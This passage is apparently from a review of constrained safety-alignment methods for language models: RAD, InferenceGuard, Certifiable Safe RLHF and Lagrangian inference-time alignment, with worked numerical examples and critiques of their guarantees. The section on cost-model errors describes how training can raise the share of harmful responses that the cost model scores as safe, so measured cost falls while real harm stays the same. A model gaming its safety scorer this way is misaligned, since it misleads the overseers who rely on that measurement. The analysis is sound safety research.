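A designer can also compare the new policy's costs with those of a reference policy. The new policy's costs are *stochastically smaller* if they exceed every threshold no more often than the reference policy's costs do. Requiring this rules out a policy that lowers the average cost but makes very high costs more likely. But the standard is relative, so a policy can meet it and still be harmful if the reference policy is harmful enough.

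*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method called RAD. RAD sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It records the improvement wherever the new policy's cost is lower, and the average improvement must reach a target κ.

This condition ignores ranks where the cost has risen, so a policy can meet it even if its worst answers become much worse. Suppose the reference policy is the assistant from the opening example, and a new policy lowers the ninety safe costs from −1 to −13 but raises the ten harmful ones from 8 to 50. The recorded improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets a target of 10. The average cost has fallen by only 6.6, however, so even a plain limit requiring an average reduction of 10 would reject the policy. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't guarantee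 the stronger property by itself, but they say that increases in cost typically approach zero as training converges.

RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. If all the weight is on the worst 10%, the policy in this example shows no improvement and fails. Equal weights give the average, and other weights give *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of the ranked costs.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, compared with 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. RAD scored about 96% with three other weightings that emphasise high costs, and 92% with equal weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, so the two measures can rank models differently. The CVaR version also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness, while the three versions at about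 96% roughly matched Safe RLHF.

On HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts outside the training data, a separate language model judged which response was less harmful. The CVaR version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%, with the rest tied. A version with exponentially increasing weights won 28% and lost 20%. The version with equal weights won 38% and lost 40%. The benefit therefore seems to come more from emphasising the tail than from comparing whole distributions.

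### Tracking the budget during generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a system designed to keep every response within its own cost budget without changing the language model's weights. InferenceGuard repeatedly generates several continuations of a response and keeps the best ones. A tracker starts at the budget d and subtracts each new cost. A continuation that uses up the budget receives a very large penalty. When costs are available only for complete responses, a small network predicts whether a partial response will end within budget.

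"Almost surely" means with probability one. The proof requires costs of zero or more, because a later negative cost could bring a response that had exceeded its budget back within it. The experiments used Safe RLHF's cost model, which can produce negative scores, so the proof would apply only if the system set those scores to zero. The theorem also assumes that some policy always stays within budget, and it covers the optimal policy, which a limited search may not find.

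With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses within budget, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. With Beaver, it also earned the highest reward of the methods tested. Its main drawback is that every response takes extra computation. The 9% failure rate on Alpaca-7B shows how far a practical search can fall short of the theorem. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, for future work.

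### When the cost model is wrong

All of these language-model methods constrain a cost model's scores, so a guarantee about those scores doesn't guarantee a limit on harm. Even if the average score is accurate on existing responses, it may not be accurate after training, because training changes which responses the language model gives.

Suppose 80% of a reference model's responses are safe and 20% are harmful. The cost model assigns a high cost to most of the harmful responses, but it misses some, which make up 1% of all responses, and gives them the same low cost as safe ones. It is therefore right about 99% of responses. If the missed responses earn 0.3 more reward than the safe ones, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 makes them about 20 times as likely relative to the safe ones. A high multiplier removes almost all the harm that the cost model detects, so the measured cost becomes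 very low. But the missed responses grow from 1% to 20% of the total, so the overall share of harmful responses is the same as before training.

None of the conditions above would catch this, because the cost model scores the missed responses as safe, even when the limit applies to the tail. The remedy is to have people or an independent judge check the new model's responses, then retrain the cost model on its mistakes. Safe RLHF did this between rounds. Han's 2026 experiments showed how much even a bias in the average score can matter.

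Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords instead of meaning. In one of their examples, the model assigns a high cost to a response that refuses to help someone break into government databases, apparently because the response contains words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". They also blame the model's training on comparisons between responses. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safe or unsafe labels, so learning to rank one safe response below another could lead the model to score the lower one as unsafe.

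That can happen, but comparisons don't make it unavoidable, since a cost model can rank the safe responses against each other and still score them all below zero. The keyword evidence is also hard to interpret. Out of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. The cost model's threshold may be in the wrong place, especially as Dai and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy.

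Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 labelled responses, with no comparisons. It classified 786 of the same 1,000 responses as safe, but the experts judged 72 of those unsafe. After training a language model against the improved cost model, they found that about 6% of the responses the cost model classified as safe were unsafe (56 of 898).

They also object that learned multipliers need tuning and guarantee the limit only on average over training. Their alternative is a fixed penalty on the excess:

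J(π) − λ × max(0, J_C(π) − d)

This avoids the all-or-nothing behaviour of an ordinary fixed penalty. In the earlier two-answer example, any λ above 0.6 makes exactly 10% of answers risky, the most the limit allows, because the penalty applies only above 10%. Unlike RePO, this method takes the average before setting negative values to zero, so the penalty is zero for the hundred answers in the opening example.

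The certificate is a theorem that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount e if λ is at least R/e, where R is the reward's largest absolute value. The best feasible policy incurs no penalty, so the new policy's penalty can't be larger than the reward it gains over that policy. That gain is at most R if rewards range from 0 to R. But Pandit and colleagues allow rewards from −R to R, so the gain can be 2R and λ has to be at least 2R/e. With R = 1, keeping the excess to 0.01 would take a λ of 200.

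The experiments used a moderate λ, chosen empirically, and did not use R. The paper also states that the method enforces safety in expectation, not for each response. The certificate therefore covers only the average learned cost of an ideal optimum, which is much less than "certifiable" suggests.

Their language model still did better than Safe RLHF's. On 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred its responses for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. The new cost model also classed 106 of the language model's 120 responses to unseen jailbreaks as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but the same cost model was used in training. Since the researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

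### When an average is the right measure

The case for limiting expected cost is partly practical, since every response contributes to the estimate and a single multiplier can enforce the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a small set of prompts to find this multiplier without changing the language model. A binary search works because the best policy's expected cost never rises as the multiplier increases. They prove a bound on the error from using a finite sample, but warn that the multiplier may be wrong if the prompts differ from those in real use.

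Averages are also easy to combine. If 70% of an assistant's work has an expected cost of 0.001 per task and the rest has 0.002, the overall expected cost is 0.0013 per task. Tail limits are harder to combine. Two independent tasks that each fail 4% of the time both meet a 5% limit on failure, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%.

An average is the right measure when twice as many incidents are about twice as bad and nobody suffers more than a small, repairable loss. Such incidents include needless refusals, rude replies, small billing errors and wasted computing time. If the same people might bear most of the harm, each group needs its own limit.

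An average cost limit is poorly suited to rare, severe harms such as deaths, leaked medical records and help with weapons. A designer could assign them enormous costs, but the estimated average would then depend on events that are probably missing from the sample. A tail limit has the same weakness. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens in fewer than one response in a million, a developer would need to observe about three million responses without one, all to prompts like those in real use. Denying the system the access it would need to cause these harms is safer.
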